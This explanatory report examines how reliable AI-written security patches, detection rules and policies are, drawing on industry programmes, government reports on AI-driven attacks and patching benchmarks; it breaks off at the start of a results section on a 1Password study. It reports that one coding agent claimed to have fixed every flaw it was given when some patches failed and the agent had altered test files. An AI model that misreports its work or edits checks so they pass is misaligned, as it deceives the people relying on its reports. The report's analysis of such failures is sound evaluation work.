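# Trusting AI-written defenses when AI also writes the attacks

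## What are AI-written defenses, and what changes when AI writes the attacks too?

An AI-written defense is a security measure drafted mainly by a large language model, whether or not a person approves it before use. These models produce text and code and can operate other software. The defenses come in three kinds. A patch changes a program's code to remove a vulnerability, which is a flaw that lets someone make the program do something its owner does not allow. A detection rule is a machine-readable pattern that raises an alert when logs, files, messages or network traffic match it. A security policy states who or what may do which action, in a form that a machine enforces, such as a cloud permission or a firewall rule. Until a few years ago, people wrote almost all of these by hand. Models now draft many of them, and models from the same developers can also find and exploit vulnerabilities.

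### Three small examples

Imagine a public library with a website. New members type their names into a form, and the program behind the form sets aside room for 64 characters. Its copying routine trusts whatever length the incoming message states, so an overlong name spills into neighboring memory and the program crashes. The patch is a bounds check, a test that the data fits before the program copies it:

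```
if (length > 64) return NAME_TOO_LONG;
copy(name, input, length);
```

The root cause is the mistake that makes the flaw possible. In this case, the routine uses a length without checking it. A proof-of-concept input (PoC), such as a very long name, shows that the flaw is real by triggering it. An exploit goes further by using the flaw for an attacker's goal, such as reading other members' records.

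If other organizations run the same software, the flaw may get a number in a public catalog called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), so that everyone can refer to it by one name. For example, CVE-2026-5194 is a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that runs on billions of devices. According to the progress report *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found the flaw and built an exploit that could forge security certificates. An attacker could then have run a fake bank website that looked genuine to visitors. The library's developers have since patched the flaw.

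The imaginary library also needs the other two kinds of defense. To detect password guessing, it adds a log rule that raises an alert when one account has ten failed logins within five minutes. To protect its data, it gives its nightly backup job only one cloud permission, which is to read the folder of member records.

### How each kind fails

Suppose a model puts the bounds check in the web form, but a separate tool for importing members from a spreadsheet calls the same copying routine. The overlong name no longer crashes the form, and all the library's tests may pass, but the hole is still open through the import tool. Such a patch is plausible, meaning it passes the checks that someone ran. A correct patch removes the root cause and leaves intended behavior unchanged, which here means putting the check inside the routine itself. A patch can also be too strict. A limit of 20 characters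 instead of 64 keeps the program safe but turns away people with long names.

Models commonly fail in these ways. Wheeler, in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide for the Open Source Security Foundation, warns that AI systems may fix a special case but miss the full vulnerability, add a new vulnerability, or interfere with correct operation. The guide cites a 2026 benchmark on which they produced a correct fix about half the time. According to the guide, they do well when a fix changes one line or a few adjacent ones, and struggle when it depends on how distant parts of a program fit together.

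A detection rule doesn't change the program, so it can't break it. It fails by missing attacks or by raising more alerts than people can handle. Suppose 10 attacks take place in a month, and the library's rule raises 200 alerts, 8 of them for real attacks. The other 192 are false positives, alerts with no attack behind them, mostly caused by members who forgot their passwords. The rule's precision, the share of alerts that are real attacks, is 4%. Its recall, the share of real attacks that raise an alert, is 80%. Raising the threshold to fifty failed logins would remove most of the false positives, but the rule would also miss more password guessing.

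A policy fails if it grants too much access or too little. If the backup job is allowed to read and delete everything in the library's cloud account, the backups still work, but anyone who takes over the job can delete the catalog and the member records. If the policy grants access to the wrong folder, the backups stop.

In all three cases, one kind of error tends to be easier to notice than the other. Members complain when the form rejects their names, analysts complain about 192 useless alerts, and a failed backup usually leaves an error message. The open import tool, the missed attack and the excessive permission don't disrupt anyone's work, so they can remain for years, and an intruder may be the first to notice them. Everyday use is therefore a poor test of a defense, and a team that judges a model's work by the absence of complaints will tend to accept the more dangerous mistakes.

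### Models at work for defenders

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give the makers of widely used software access to Mythos Preview before models of similar ability became common. Anthropic reported that in the first month, it and about 50 partners found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. The project later added about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body.

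Most of those findings remain confidential, because publishing a flaw before its patch is widely installed helps attackers. The firmer numbers come from Anthropic's own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects. Mythos Preview rated 6,202 of its findings as high or critical severity. By May 22, reviewers, nearly all from six independent security firms, had examined 1,752 of these. They confirmed 1,587 as real vulnerabilities, a false-positive rate of about 9%, and agreed with the high or critical rating for 1,094.

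That is good evidence that the model finds real flaws, but it is not evidence about its patches. Of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers, only 75 had been patched, partly because the reports were recent and partly because maintainers had more of them than they could handle. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) objected to the whole account. He called the data "fishy", criticized Anthropic for withholding details, and denied that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models do, though he offered no measurements for that last point. His complaint about disclosure was better supported. Garrity, in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that Anthropic published a ledger of its reports in May and then did not update it for months.

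A smaller figure in Anthropic's report is more relevant to AI-written defenses. Anthropic sells Claude Security, a tool that scans a customer's code and proposes fixes. In the tool's first three weeks, customers used it with the publicly available model Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributes the pace largely to the fact that customers were repairing their own code and didn't have to wait for volunteers. The figure doesn't show how many of the patches were correct.

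OpenAI, the developer of the GPT models, runs a comparable effort called Daybreak. OpenAI describes it as a loop in which defenders list their systems, find, validate, assign and repair flaws, and then prove the repair. Daybreak combines OpenAI's models with Codex, its coding agent, and Codex Security, a product for investigating and fixing flaws. It also includes GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model that the company releases only to defenders it trusts. OpenAI reported that this model scored 85.6% on CyberGym, against 81.8% for the general GPT-5.5. CyberGym mainly tests whether a model can produce a PoC for a known vulnerability. Defenders need that skill to confirm a bug, and attackers need it to start on an exploit, so the score measures a model's readiness for both jobs but is weak evidence of its ability to repair flaws. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) announced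 the August expansion of a partner program that builds such models into other firms' security products.

Patch the Planet is the part of Daybreak that serves open-source software. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) says it pairs AI-assisted research with expert human review so that maintainers don't receive more unchecked reports. The security firm Trail of Bits supplies engineers, who sort the findings and work on fixes with the maintainers. According to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet*, the engineers filed 64 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) and 51 issues (reports of problems) across 19 projects in the first week. Maintainers had already merged 37 of the pull requests, and 19 of the issues had been closed with a fix.

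The 64 pull requests include new tests, scanning tools and ordinary features, and Trail of Bits does not separate what a model drafted from what an engineer wrote, so they can't be counted as 64 AI-written patches. In aiohttp, a Python networking library, the maintainers wrote all eight fixes themselves within hours of a private report. A merge shows that a maintainer found a change acceptable, which is some evidence of quality but does not show that the root cause is gone. The firm's engineers also found that models rate every finding as critical unless given explicit guidance on severity. Putting a project's own security documentation where the model would consult it cut false positives sharply.

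All three programs center on flaws in code. Their results bear on patches, and hardly at all on detection rules or security policies.

### Models at work for attackers

Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to defenders, was also the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network built by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI reported in April 2026 that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and that the network was small and weakly defended.

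By December the institute had a much harder range called Zero Energy, a practice network that took five months to build and has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models took control of their target in every completed run, without human help. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) puts the totals at 12 of 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. A typical success cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

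The conditions favored the models. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports the institute's caveats that it had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, that a setup error gave them a better starting position than intended, and that the network was small and lacked the cloud services most organizations use. The range also had automated protection on its machines, but no security staff or AI system responding to alerts. The result therefore shows that these models can defeat well-configured preventive controls when nobody is monitoring the network, but not how they would fare against detection rules with someone acting on the alerts.

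The real attacks described in official accounts are cruder and already widespread. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote at the end of November 2026 that it had responded to "numerous incidents" in which attackers used agentic offensive frameworks, software in which language models carry out stages of an attack. The victims included federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) adds that these frameworks let attackers work faster and reach more organizations, but with the same techniques and against the same vulnerabilities as before. *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) notes that the agency would not say how many federal bodies were affected, so the scale is hard to judge.

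Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave a similar account a week earlier. It had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, none of them using new weaknesses, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The NCSC thought good basic security could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. It also found the frameworks noisy and easy to detect for now, but warned that later ones might be stealthier. As recently as September, attacks had not risen to match the record number of patches that software makers were issuing, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026).

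### What changes for the defender

The most obvious change is speed. Every patch leaves a gap between the discovery of a flaw and users installing the repair, and Anthropic argues that models like Mythos Preview make that gap more dangerous by reducing the time and cost of developing an exploit. Defenders respond by shortening their review or letting machines act before people do. According to Constantin (2026), in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*, the FBI now recommends containing AI-driven attacks automatically and reserving human approval for steps such as payments. With automatic containment, a mistaken rule can cut off a legitimate user before anyone has checked the rule.

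Thoroughness matters at least as much. The NCSC says the attack frameworks search exhaustively, and warns that a forgotten key or unprotected interface that "might once have gone unnoticed for years" can turn up in minutes. Imperfect defenses can therefore rely less on luck. The library's import tool might have stayed open for a decade because no human attacker would have bothered to try it, but a cheap automated search will.

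The NCSC found that attackers mostly run their frameworks on cheap open models, which anyone can download, or on commercial models they access through illegal resellers. Attackers who buy access to commercial models can end up using the same model family that wrote the victim's patch. A model family is a group of models from one developer that share much of their training data and methods, as OpenAI's GPT models do.

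Models in the same family can differ greatly in ability, as GPT-5.6 Sol's failures and GPT-6 Astra's successes show. They may still share blind spots, which are kinds of cases they systematically miss. If one model overlooks the import tool when writing the library's patch, and a second overlooks it when reviewing the patch, the second model's approval adds almost no assurance. An attacker's model that does check the import tool could then find a vulnerability in the library that both models missed.

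A defender who receives an AI-written defense therefore needs to find out whether the defense is good and whether its checker fails in the same cases as the defense's author.

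## How often do AI-written patches fix the vulnerability?

On PatchBench, a demanding test from September 2026, the best AI system correctly fixed 59.2% of the vulnerabilities, although its patches stopped the original proof-of-concept exploit (PoC) in 97.2% of cases. *PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 systems on 213 vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs. On average, the systems stopped the PoC in 83.1% of cases but correctly fixed only 45.3% of the vulnerabilities. Counting every stopped PoC as a fix would have overstated their average success rate by a factor of 1.83.

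Each of the 11 systems is an agent, meaning a language model inside a program, called a framework, that lets it read files, edit code and run commands over many steps. Frameworks include OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, and OpenHands, which is open source and works with models from several developers.

### A crash in one place, a mistake in another

CVE-2022-1276, a flaw in mruby, shows how a patch can stop the PoC without fixing the vulnerability. mruby is a compact version of the Ruby programming language. Its compiler translates a program into simple instructions, which its virtual machine carries out. Both rely on the same rule for function calls. If a call has 14 arguments or fewer, the compiler puts each one in its own slot. If it has 15 or more, the compiler packs them into an array and puts the array in a single slot. The virtual machine counts the arguments to work out which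 layout to expect.

The compiler applied this rule wrongly for one kind of assignment. The assigned value and a keyword argument add two to the argument count, so 13 ordinary arguments make 15 in all, and the compiler should pack them. Its check used 14 instead of 13, so it left them unpacked. The virtual machine counted 15, so it treated an ordinary value as the address of an array. It then read memory outside the permitted area, and the program crashed.

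The crash report came from a sanitizer, a testing tool that stops a program when it misuses memory and lists the functions active at that moment (the crash stack). The compiler had already finished, so the report showed only the failure in the virtual machine.

mruby's developers corrected the compiler's condition. The AI agent instead added a check to the virtual machine, at the point of the crash, that the first argument is an array. This stopped the PoC, but Shen and colleagues found that other routines in the virtual machine read arguments the same way without the new check. A similar assignment to part of an array, instead of part of a string, still read outside the permitted memory. The patch also failed if the first argument happened to be a real array. The check then let it through, and the virtual machine took the contents of that array for the full list of arguments. The program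 carried on with the wrong data and gave no sign of trouble.

### A near-perfect score on an older benchmark

The mruby flaw comes from SEC-bench, a benchmark that accepts a patch if the original proof of concept no longer causes a crash. *SEC-bench* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested three coding agents on 200 real flaws, and none patched more than 34.0%. Shen and colleagues later ran Codex with the model GPT-5.6 Sol on a version with 300 flaws, and its patches passed for 97.3% of them.

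Some of that rise is surely real progress, but 81% of Codex's patches changed a function on the crash stack. The developers had fixed 92 of the flaws somewhere else, and for those flaws, 64% of the agent's patches still changed a function on the stack and passed. An edit near the crash can be correct, but the mruby patch shows why it is suspect when the known fix is elsewhere.

Memorization is another reason for doubt. SEC-bench uses public flaws with public fixes, which a model may have met in training. To see how often agents reproduced those fixes, Shen and colleagues built a similarity score called DiffBLEU:

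```
DiffBLEU = 0.3 × T + 0.3 × K + 0.2 × C + 0.2 × D
```

T measures how much the changed code in the two patches overlaps, and K measures the same overlap but gives more weight to the programming language's keywords. C compares the structure of the surrounding code, such as its branches and loops, and D compares how data moves between variables in that code. Comments and the wording of error messages don't count, so an agent can't lower its score by rephrasing them. The researchers treated a score above 0.75 as a sign of memorization. They chose that threshold using 100 patches that three people had judged by hand, and it produced no false positives on another 100.

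About 25% of the agents' patches on SEC-bench scored above the threshold. The share was 22.0% for Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, 24.3% for OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash, and 27.7% for Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8. In one case, Codex's patch put the same condition in the same place as the developers' patch, with the same return value, and the two differed mainly in a comment and an error message.

However, DiffBLEU measures only resemblance, and a patch can resemble the developers' fix without being memorized, because there are only so many sensible ways to write a missing bounds check. The same three models scored above the threshold for only 11% of patches on average when they worked without an agent framework and saw just the vulnerable code. Shen and colleagues suggest that an agent's wider view of the code helps the model recall the old fix, but it could equally help the model work out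 the right fix, which would then look like the developers' own. They acknowledge that nobody outside the companies can check the training data. Even if every match came from memory, a quarter of the patches could not account for a rise from 34% to 97%, so the weak check probably matters more.

### How PatchBench tests a patch

PatchBench starts from ARVO, a public collection of reproducible past flaws. Shen and colleagues kept only flaws whose fix lies outside the crash stack, so that an agent can't find where to make the fix just by following the sanitizer's report. They also limited the overlap between two lists of functions, those active when the program first reached the site of the fix and those active at the crash. The number of functions on both lists, divided by the number of distinct functions on either, had to be at most one half. If the lists have 6 and 8 functions with 4 in common,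 for example, the ratio is 4/10 and the flaw qualifies.

To keep agents from succeeding through memorization, the researchers moved each old flaw into newer code. They reversed the historical fix to get a change that reintroduces the flaw, then searched for the newest version of the project where this change could still be applied. In that version, the PoC had to trigger the same error, and the old fix had to stop it. The researchers then rewrote the code around the flaw so that an agent reciting the historical patch word for word would fail. These rewrites kept the code's behavior the same and included renaming variables, restructuring loops and moving a condition into a new function.

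The researchers also checked the historical fixes by hand, because some did not fix the vulnerability. In one case from the graphics library Skia, the commit that ARVO lists as the repair only changed the format of the test input, so the PoC stopped working while the flaw remained. They discarded such cases and removed unrelated edits from the remaining fixes, which gave every task a reference patch known to be good. The final set has 213 tasks from 32 projects and covers 16 types of weakness.

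On these tasks, the share of patches above the memorization threshold fell to between 0% and 1.4% for the three agents measured. Part of that drop may reflect the tasks' difficulty rather than the removal of a memory aid, since about 40% of the patches changed entirely different parts of the code from the reference patch.

An agent's patch must pass a security check and a semantic check. The security check uses fuzzing, running a program on many automatically generated inputs to find those that make it fail. One fuzzer spends ten minutes following the execution path of the original proof of concept and branching off from it, which added a median of 33 crashing inputs per flaw. A conventional fuzzer then explores more widely for another ten minutes, which added a median of 4. The patched program must handle all these crashing inputs without a sanitizer error.

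The semantic check asks whether the program still does its job. It compares the agent's version with the version that has the reference patch, in three ways:

- Harmless inputs must not cause any sanitizer error.
- The program must produce the same output on those inputs, such as the same decoded values or the same files. This is the output-state check.
- The program must pass every one of the project's own tests that the reference version passes.

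### What the agents achieved

Each agent received the full source code, the PoC, the sanitizer's report, and commands to build and run the program. Its instructions were to fix the root cause. It had no web access and could spend up to $5 per task. Atlantis, which runs four groups of agents at once, could spend $20.

| Agent and model | Stopped the PoC | Passed security check | Passed semantic check | Solved |
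|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 70.0% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 68.1% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 | 92.0% | 70.9% | 66.7% | 48.4% |
| OpenHands, Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.0% | 71.8% | 62.0% | 47.9% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 64.8% | 44.1% |
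| Buttercup, GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.3% | 58.2% | 64.8% | 42.7% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 56.8% | 42.3% |
| OpenHands, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.9% | 65.3% | 61.0% | 38.0% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 48.8% | 60.6% | 31.5% |
| RoboDuck, GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.5% | 39.9% | 51.6% | 29.6% |

The PoC results are a poor guide even to which agent is better. OpenHands with GPT-5 stopped 96.2% of PoCs, compared with 77.9% for OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash, but solved slightly fewer tasks.

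Patches changed the program's behavior more often than they introduced memory errors. On average, 95.7% of patches caused no sanitizer error on harmless inputs, but 75.5% passed the output-state check and 79.9% passed the project's tests.

A higher spending limit hardly helped. When Shen and colleagues raised it to $25 per task for three agents, the success rate of Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 59.2% to 61.5%, with no gain beyond $15. All 11 agents failed on the same 67 tasks, which may mean the models share blind spots.

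Atlantis, Buttercup and RoboDuck are specialized systems from the top three teams in a 2025 patching competition. Buttercup and RoboDuck did worse than Codex and OpenHands when all four used GPT-5.6 Sol. Their designers had built them around weaker models, and the fixed procedures that helped those models now interfere with the work of a stronger one. For example, Buttercup produced no patch in almost a quarter of its tasks because its search component failed to find the relevant code.

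PatchBench deliberately selects flaws whose cause lies away from the crash, so these rates don't estimate how often agents fix everyday vulnerabilities. On SEC-bench, fewer than a third of the flaws are of that kind. The models tested are also no longer the newest, and none of the agents used GPT-6.2 Astra or Anthropic's later model, Claude Fable 5.2. GPT-6.2 Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on AISI's hardest practice network, but that doesn't show that it is similarly better at patching.

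The validation sometimes accepts bad patches and sometimes rejects good ones. A strict check might reject good patches, so the researchers removed the output-state check to see what it contributed, and the solved rate rose by 8.1 percentage points on average. They then read all 18 Codex patches that had failed only this check and found that none had fixed the vulnerability, so for Codex, at least, the check was catching real failures.

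Manual review found that 7.1% of the Codex patches that had passed every check, and 6.8% of the Atlantis ones, only partly fixed the root cause. Excluding these patches would lower Codex's success rate from 59% of tasks to about 55%.

### How the patches go wrong

The most common failure is a patch that blocks the reported crash without fixing its cause. The agent adds a bounds check, an early exit or a larger buffer where the sanitizer reported the crash, but other inputs can still reach the same flaw. Shen and colleagues found this in 41 of the 81 Codex patches that stopped the PoC but failed a later check, 47 of 87 for Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8, and 39 of 72 for OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash. In the chemistry library RDKit, Codex enlarged one list just before it overflowed, but other inputs carried the same bad values into different lists and overflowed those.

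Some agents stop the crash by changing later code in a way that makes the program give the wrong result. The 3D-model library Assimp had a loop that skipped a face of a model without advancing its counter. Claude Code rewrote the loop with a new counter, which stopped the overflow but made the program return a different number of faces and a different layout. The researchers give no overall count of such patches, but 15 of the 18 Codex patches that only the output-state check caught fit this pattern.

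An agent can also stop a crash by deleting the code that causes it. This is sometimes the right fix, such as removing the second release when a program releases the same memory twice. In the network-analysis library nDPI, however, Buttercup stopped an overflow by removing the entire block that extracts information from encrypted connections, so the library could no longer extract that information.

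The remaining pattern is a check so broad that it rejects valid input, like the 20-character limit on the library's form. Shen and colleagues found it less often, because agents usually write checks that are too narrow. It accounts for the other 3 of the 18 Codex patches. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) describes a case from the programming language PHP. Its `range()` function, which lists the values between two endpoints, crashed when one endpoint was a number and the other an empty list. One patch prevents the crash by raising an error unless both endpoints are text, and it passes PHP's existing tests. But PHP is supposed to accept a number together with a numeral written as text, so the patch would break any website that relies on this behavior.

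An ordinary review of test results can miss all four patterns. The agent's own account is even less reliable. In *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (Xu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that it had fixed all 19 Java flaws it was given. When the researchers ran the full tests, 16 patches passed. In the other three cases, the program failed its tests or the agent had modified the test files. Even the 16 are only plausible patches, because the researchers counted a patch as correct if it passed the PoC and the functional tests.

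### Are the patches getting better?

The clearest evidence of a trend comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the 2025 final, seven autonomous systems had to find and patch flaws that experts had planted in real open-source projects. Because the flaws were new, there were no earlier fixes for the models to memorize. According to Xu and colleagues, the finalists together found 54 of the 70 planted flaws and patched 43, although other papers put the total planted at 63.

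The competition is a poor measure of patching skill because several systems broke down partway through. One very large project needed about a terabyte of disk space, and two leading teams began to do worse around the time it appeared. In *SoK*, a study by organizers and participants, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) therefore tested Claude Code separately under laboratory conditions, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For 53 of the 63 flaws, it produced a patch that passed every automated check. Two experts then read those patches and rejected 20, leaving correct patches for 33 flaws, or 52%.

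In early 2026 the competition's winners repeated the exercise with newer agents. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) covers ten combinations of framework and model. The frameworks were Claude Code, Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and GitHub's Copilot. The models were Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, GPT-5.2 Codex, GPT-5.3 Codex and Gemini 3 Pro. Each agent had up to three attempts per flaw and received the error messages from any failed attempt. The best combinations correctly patched about 45 of the 63 flaws (71%), and the weakest about 36 (57%).

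Even the weakest combination beat the 2025 baseline, though only by about three flaws. Team Atlanta ran each combination once because its members read every patch by hand, so a difference of three could be luck, but a gain of 12 is less likely to be. The comparison may understate the improvement, since Zhang and colleagues describe the baseline as the combined result of three runs. Some of the same people judged the patches in both studies, so the standard should have been fairly consistent.

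Reliability improved less evenly. In 2025, 62% of the patches that passed the automated checks were correct. In 2026, the figure was about 80% for the best combinations but about 60% for the weakest. So some newer agents fixed more flaws than the old one, but their passing patches were no more likely to be correct.

Across the ten combinations, Team Atlanta sorted 145 patches that had passed the automated checks and were still wrong. Some had more than one fault:

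| Fault | Patches |
|---|---|
| Changed or broke normal behavior | 55 |
| Treated the symptom, not the root cause | 38 |
| Added a guard that was too weak or incomplete | 28 |
| Used an unsuitable function or data type | 15 |
| Chose the wrong kind of protection | 15 |
| Reviewers disagreed | 4 |

Correcting some of these faults requires knowledge that no crash report contains. A flaw planted in Wireshark, a tool for inspecting network traffic, made the program allocate memory based on the length given in an incoming packet. An attacker can set that length to any number, but many agents wrote patches that still relied on it. For a variant of a famous flaw in the logging library Log4j, the right fix was to turn off a dangerous lookup feature, but many agents restricted it to certain protocols instead.

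Le, Shi and Xing found a similar trend using a different measure. They collected 112 past bugs from 84 projects in C/C++, Go and Rust, and ran three Claude models in the same framework, OpenCode. They checked the patches against both the PoC and tests that the projects' maintainers had written for their own fixes. Those tests usually cover inputs close to the bug and reflect what the maintainers wanted the program to do.

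| Model | Stopped the PoC | Passed the maintainers' tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 60.7% |

In Le and colleagues' results, the share of patches passing the maintainers' tests rose by 16.9 percentage points from the oldest model to the newest, while the share stopping the PoC rose by 12.5. These figures don't support their description of the pass rate on the maintainers' tests as improving much more slowly. The gap between the two rates is narrowing but still large, and about a third of the Opus 4.7 patches that stopped the PoC failed the maintainers' tests.

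A patch can close the flaw and still fail those tests because it rejects an input that the maintainers wanted to accept, as in the PHP example. Such a patch doesn't meet the definition of a correct patch, but a defender facing an active attack might prefer it to no patch.

### Why the published rates don't form a series

Two other studies report much lower figures. In *PATCHEVAL*, Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested ten models and three agent frameworks on 230 vulnerabilities in Python, JavaScript and Go. The best system, SWE-Agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro, repaired 53 of them, or 23.0%. The other models included GPT-4.1, o3, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2. In *Why LLMs Fail*, Al-Maamari (2026) had a model write five patches for each of 64 Java flaws from the Vul4J collection. Of the 319 patches he could evaluate, 79 were correct, or 24.8%. The paper names the model as Gemini 2.0 Flash in some places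 and Gemini 3.0 Flash in others, so it's unclear which model produced the result.

The systems that scored 23% in November 2025 and 59% in September 2026 worked under very different conditions, and conditions alone can shift a score by that much. The two scores therefore don't show that AI patching more than doubled in ten months. In PatchEval's main experiment, a system saw the vulnerable function and had one attempt. Gemini 2.5 Pro on its own repaired 52 flaws that way. When Wei and colleagues gave the same model its test results and let it try again on the same flaws, it repaired 122 after five rounds and 134 (58%) after ten. Part of the gain may be a better fit to the tests rather than better repairs, because the feedback came from the same PoC and functional tests that decided the score.

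Repair rates also depend on what the model is told. SWE-Agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro made 53 repairs when given the vulnerable function, but only 32 when it had to find the function itself. Le and colleagues measured the effect of smaller details that many benchmarks don't disclose. On C and C++ bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.0 stopped the PoC in 72% of cases, and in 92% once the prompt explained how to build and test the project. On Go bugs, showing the model the PoC as readable code raised the rate from 69.4% to 95.2%. Its success on the maintainers' tests, which are stricter, rose only from 41.9% to 48.4%.

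Some test set-ups let agents find the existing fix. Le and colleagues saw one agent search the web for the bug, download the official fix and copy its approach. Another agent found the fix in the project's version history. Both patches passed every test. An agent that works this way would do worse on a new vulnerability, because no fix exists yet.

Al-Maamari used the simplest set-up. The model received the vulnerable code, the type of weakness and a short instruction to repair it, with no tools and only one attempt. Of its patches, 13.2% didn't compile. He classed 51.4% as both insecure and damaging to the program, but "damaging" often meant failing very few tests, since the median patch passed 99.9% of the tests that the human fix passes. The 10.3% of patches that passed all functional tests but left the flaw exploitable were more worrying.

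How hard a type of flaw is to patch also depends on the set-up. In Al-Maamari's data, infinite loops were the easiest of the common types, with 45% of patches correct, while no patch fixed a flaw in input validation. In the AI Cyber Challenge, infinite loops were among the hardest. Zhang and colleagues list seven Java flaws that neither the finalists nor the two comparison agents ever patched correctly, and four of them were infinite loops. This is probably because Al-Maamari showed the model the faulty code, whereas the competition's systems had to start from a program that had stopped responding, which gives few clues about where the mistake is.

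A small test from mid-2026 shows how much a study's fix rate depends on how it describes the flaws to the models. *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated* (2026) covers five models and 20 recent vulnerabilities in Python projects. GPT-5.5 did best, succeeding in 30 of 60 runs. It fixed 12 of the 20 flaws when given the full public advisory, 10 when given only the location and a slight hint, and 8 when told only what an attacker could do. In JupyterHub, a system for sharing computing notebooks, the smaller model GPT-5.4-mini opened the right file but tightened the wrong exemption in the protection against forged requests. All the existing tests passed even though the vulnerable path was still open.

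The table sets the main figures beside the conditions that produced them.

| Study | System behind the figure | What it had to work with | What counted as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | SWE-Agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro | The vulnerable function, one attempt | PoC and functional tests | 23.0% of 230 flaws |
| Al-Maamari | Gemini Flash | The vulnerable code, one prompt, no tools | PoC and functional tests | 24.8% of 319 patches |
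| Team Atlanta | Best of ten combinations | PoC and crash log, three attempts with feedback | Automated checks and human review | About 71% of 63 flaws |
| Shen and colleagues | Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | PoC, crash report, build and run commands | Many PoCs, matching output, project tests | 59.2% of 213 flaws |
| Le and colleagues | OpenCode, Claude Opus 4.7 | Bug report, build and test instructions | Maintainers' tests | 60.7% of 112 bugs |

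The reruns by Team Atlanta and by Le and colleagues are better evidence of progress than any trend across the table's results, because comparisons within one study hold most of these conditions fixed. The most useful rate for a defender is the one whose conditions best match their own in what the agent will know about the flaw, whether it can run the program, and how strictly someone will check the result. The same conditions matter for other headline figures, including a disputed 26% success rate from a study by the software company 1Password.

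## Why is the 26% success rate in the 1Password study disputed?

The password manager company 1Password reported in August 2026 that AI models had cleanly fixed a vulnerability in only 26.0% of about 6,000 attempts. Critics objected to the prompts, the grading and the choice of vulnerabilities. In a reanalysis, Trail of Bits found that 86% of the patches it counted had blocked the exploit. Both figures can be accurate because 1Password counted complete repairs and Trail of Bits counted patches that stopped one known exploit.

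### How the study worked

In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, each in its developer's own coding agent, on six flaws in widely used open-source software: the Linux kernel (a flaw nicknamed Copy Fail), Google Chrome, the mail server Exim, the messaging system ActiveMQ, the AI development library Spring AI, and Google's coding tool Gemini CLI. The flaws averaged 9.1 on the standard ten-point severity scale. All became public between March 26 and May 12, 2026, so the fixes were unlikely to be in the models' training data. The maintainers' fix for each flaw had changed several files, functions or code paths.

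In *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026), Hoodlet said the team wanted flaws serious enough that defenders would need a fix quickly, because those defenders might well ask a model for one.

Each model made 20 attempts at each flaw for every combination of three working modes and nine prompts:

```
2 models × 6 flaws × 3 modes × 9 prompts × 20 attempts = 6,480 attempts
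```

In one mode the model wrote its patch in a single pass. In another it could revise the patch after a validator checked it, and in the third it explored the code freely. The prompts differed in style, instructions, and how complete and correct their information was. Some deliberately gave the wrong cause or fix.

The researchers did not allow the models to look up the maintainers' fix. They used an automated check to review the record of every attempt and excluded 400 in which a model seemed to have searched for the fix, leaving 6,080 patches. The exclusion lowers the success rate, but it suits the study's purpose, because a defender with a newly discovered flaw has no official fix to copy.

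### What the models achieved

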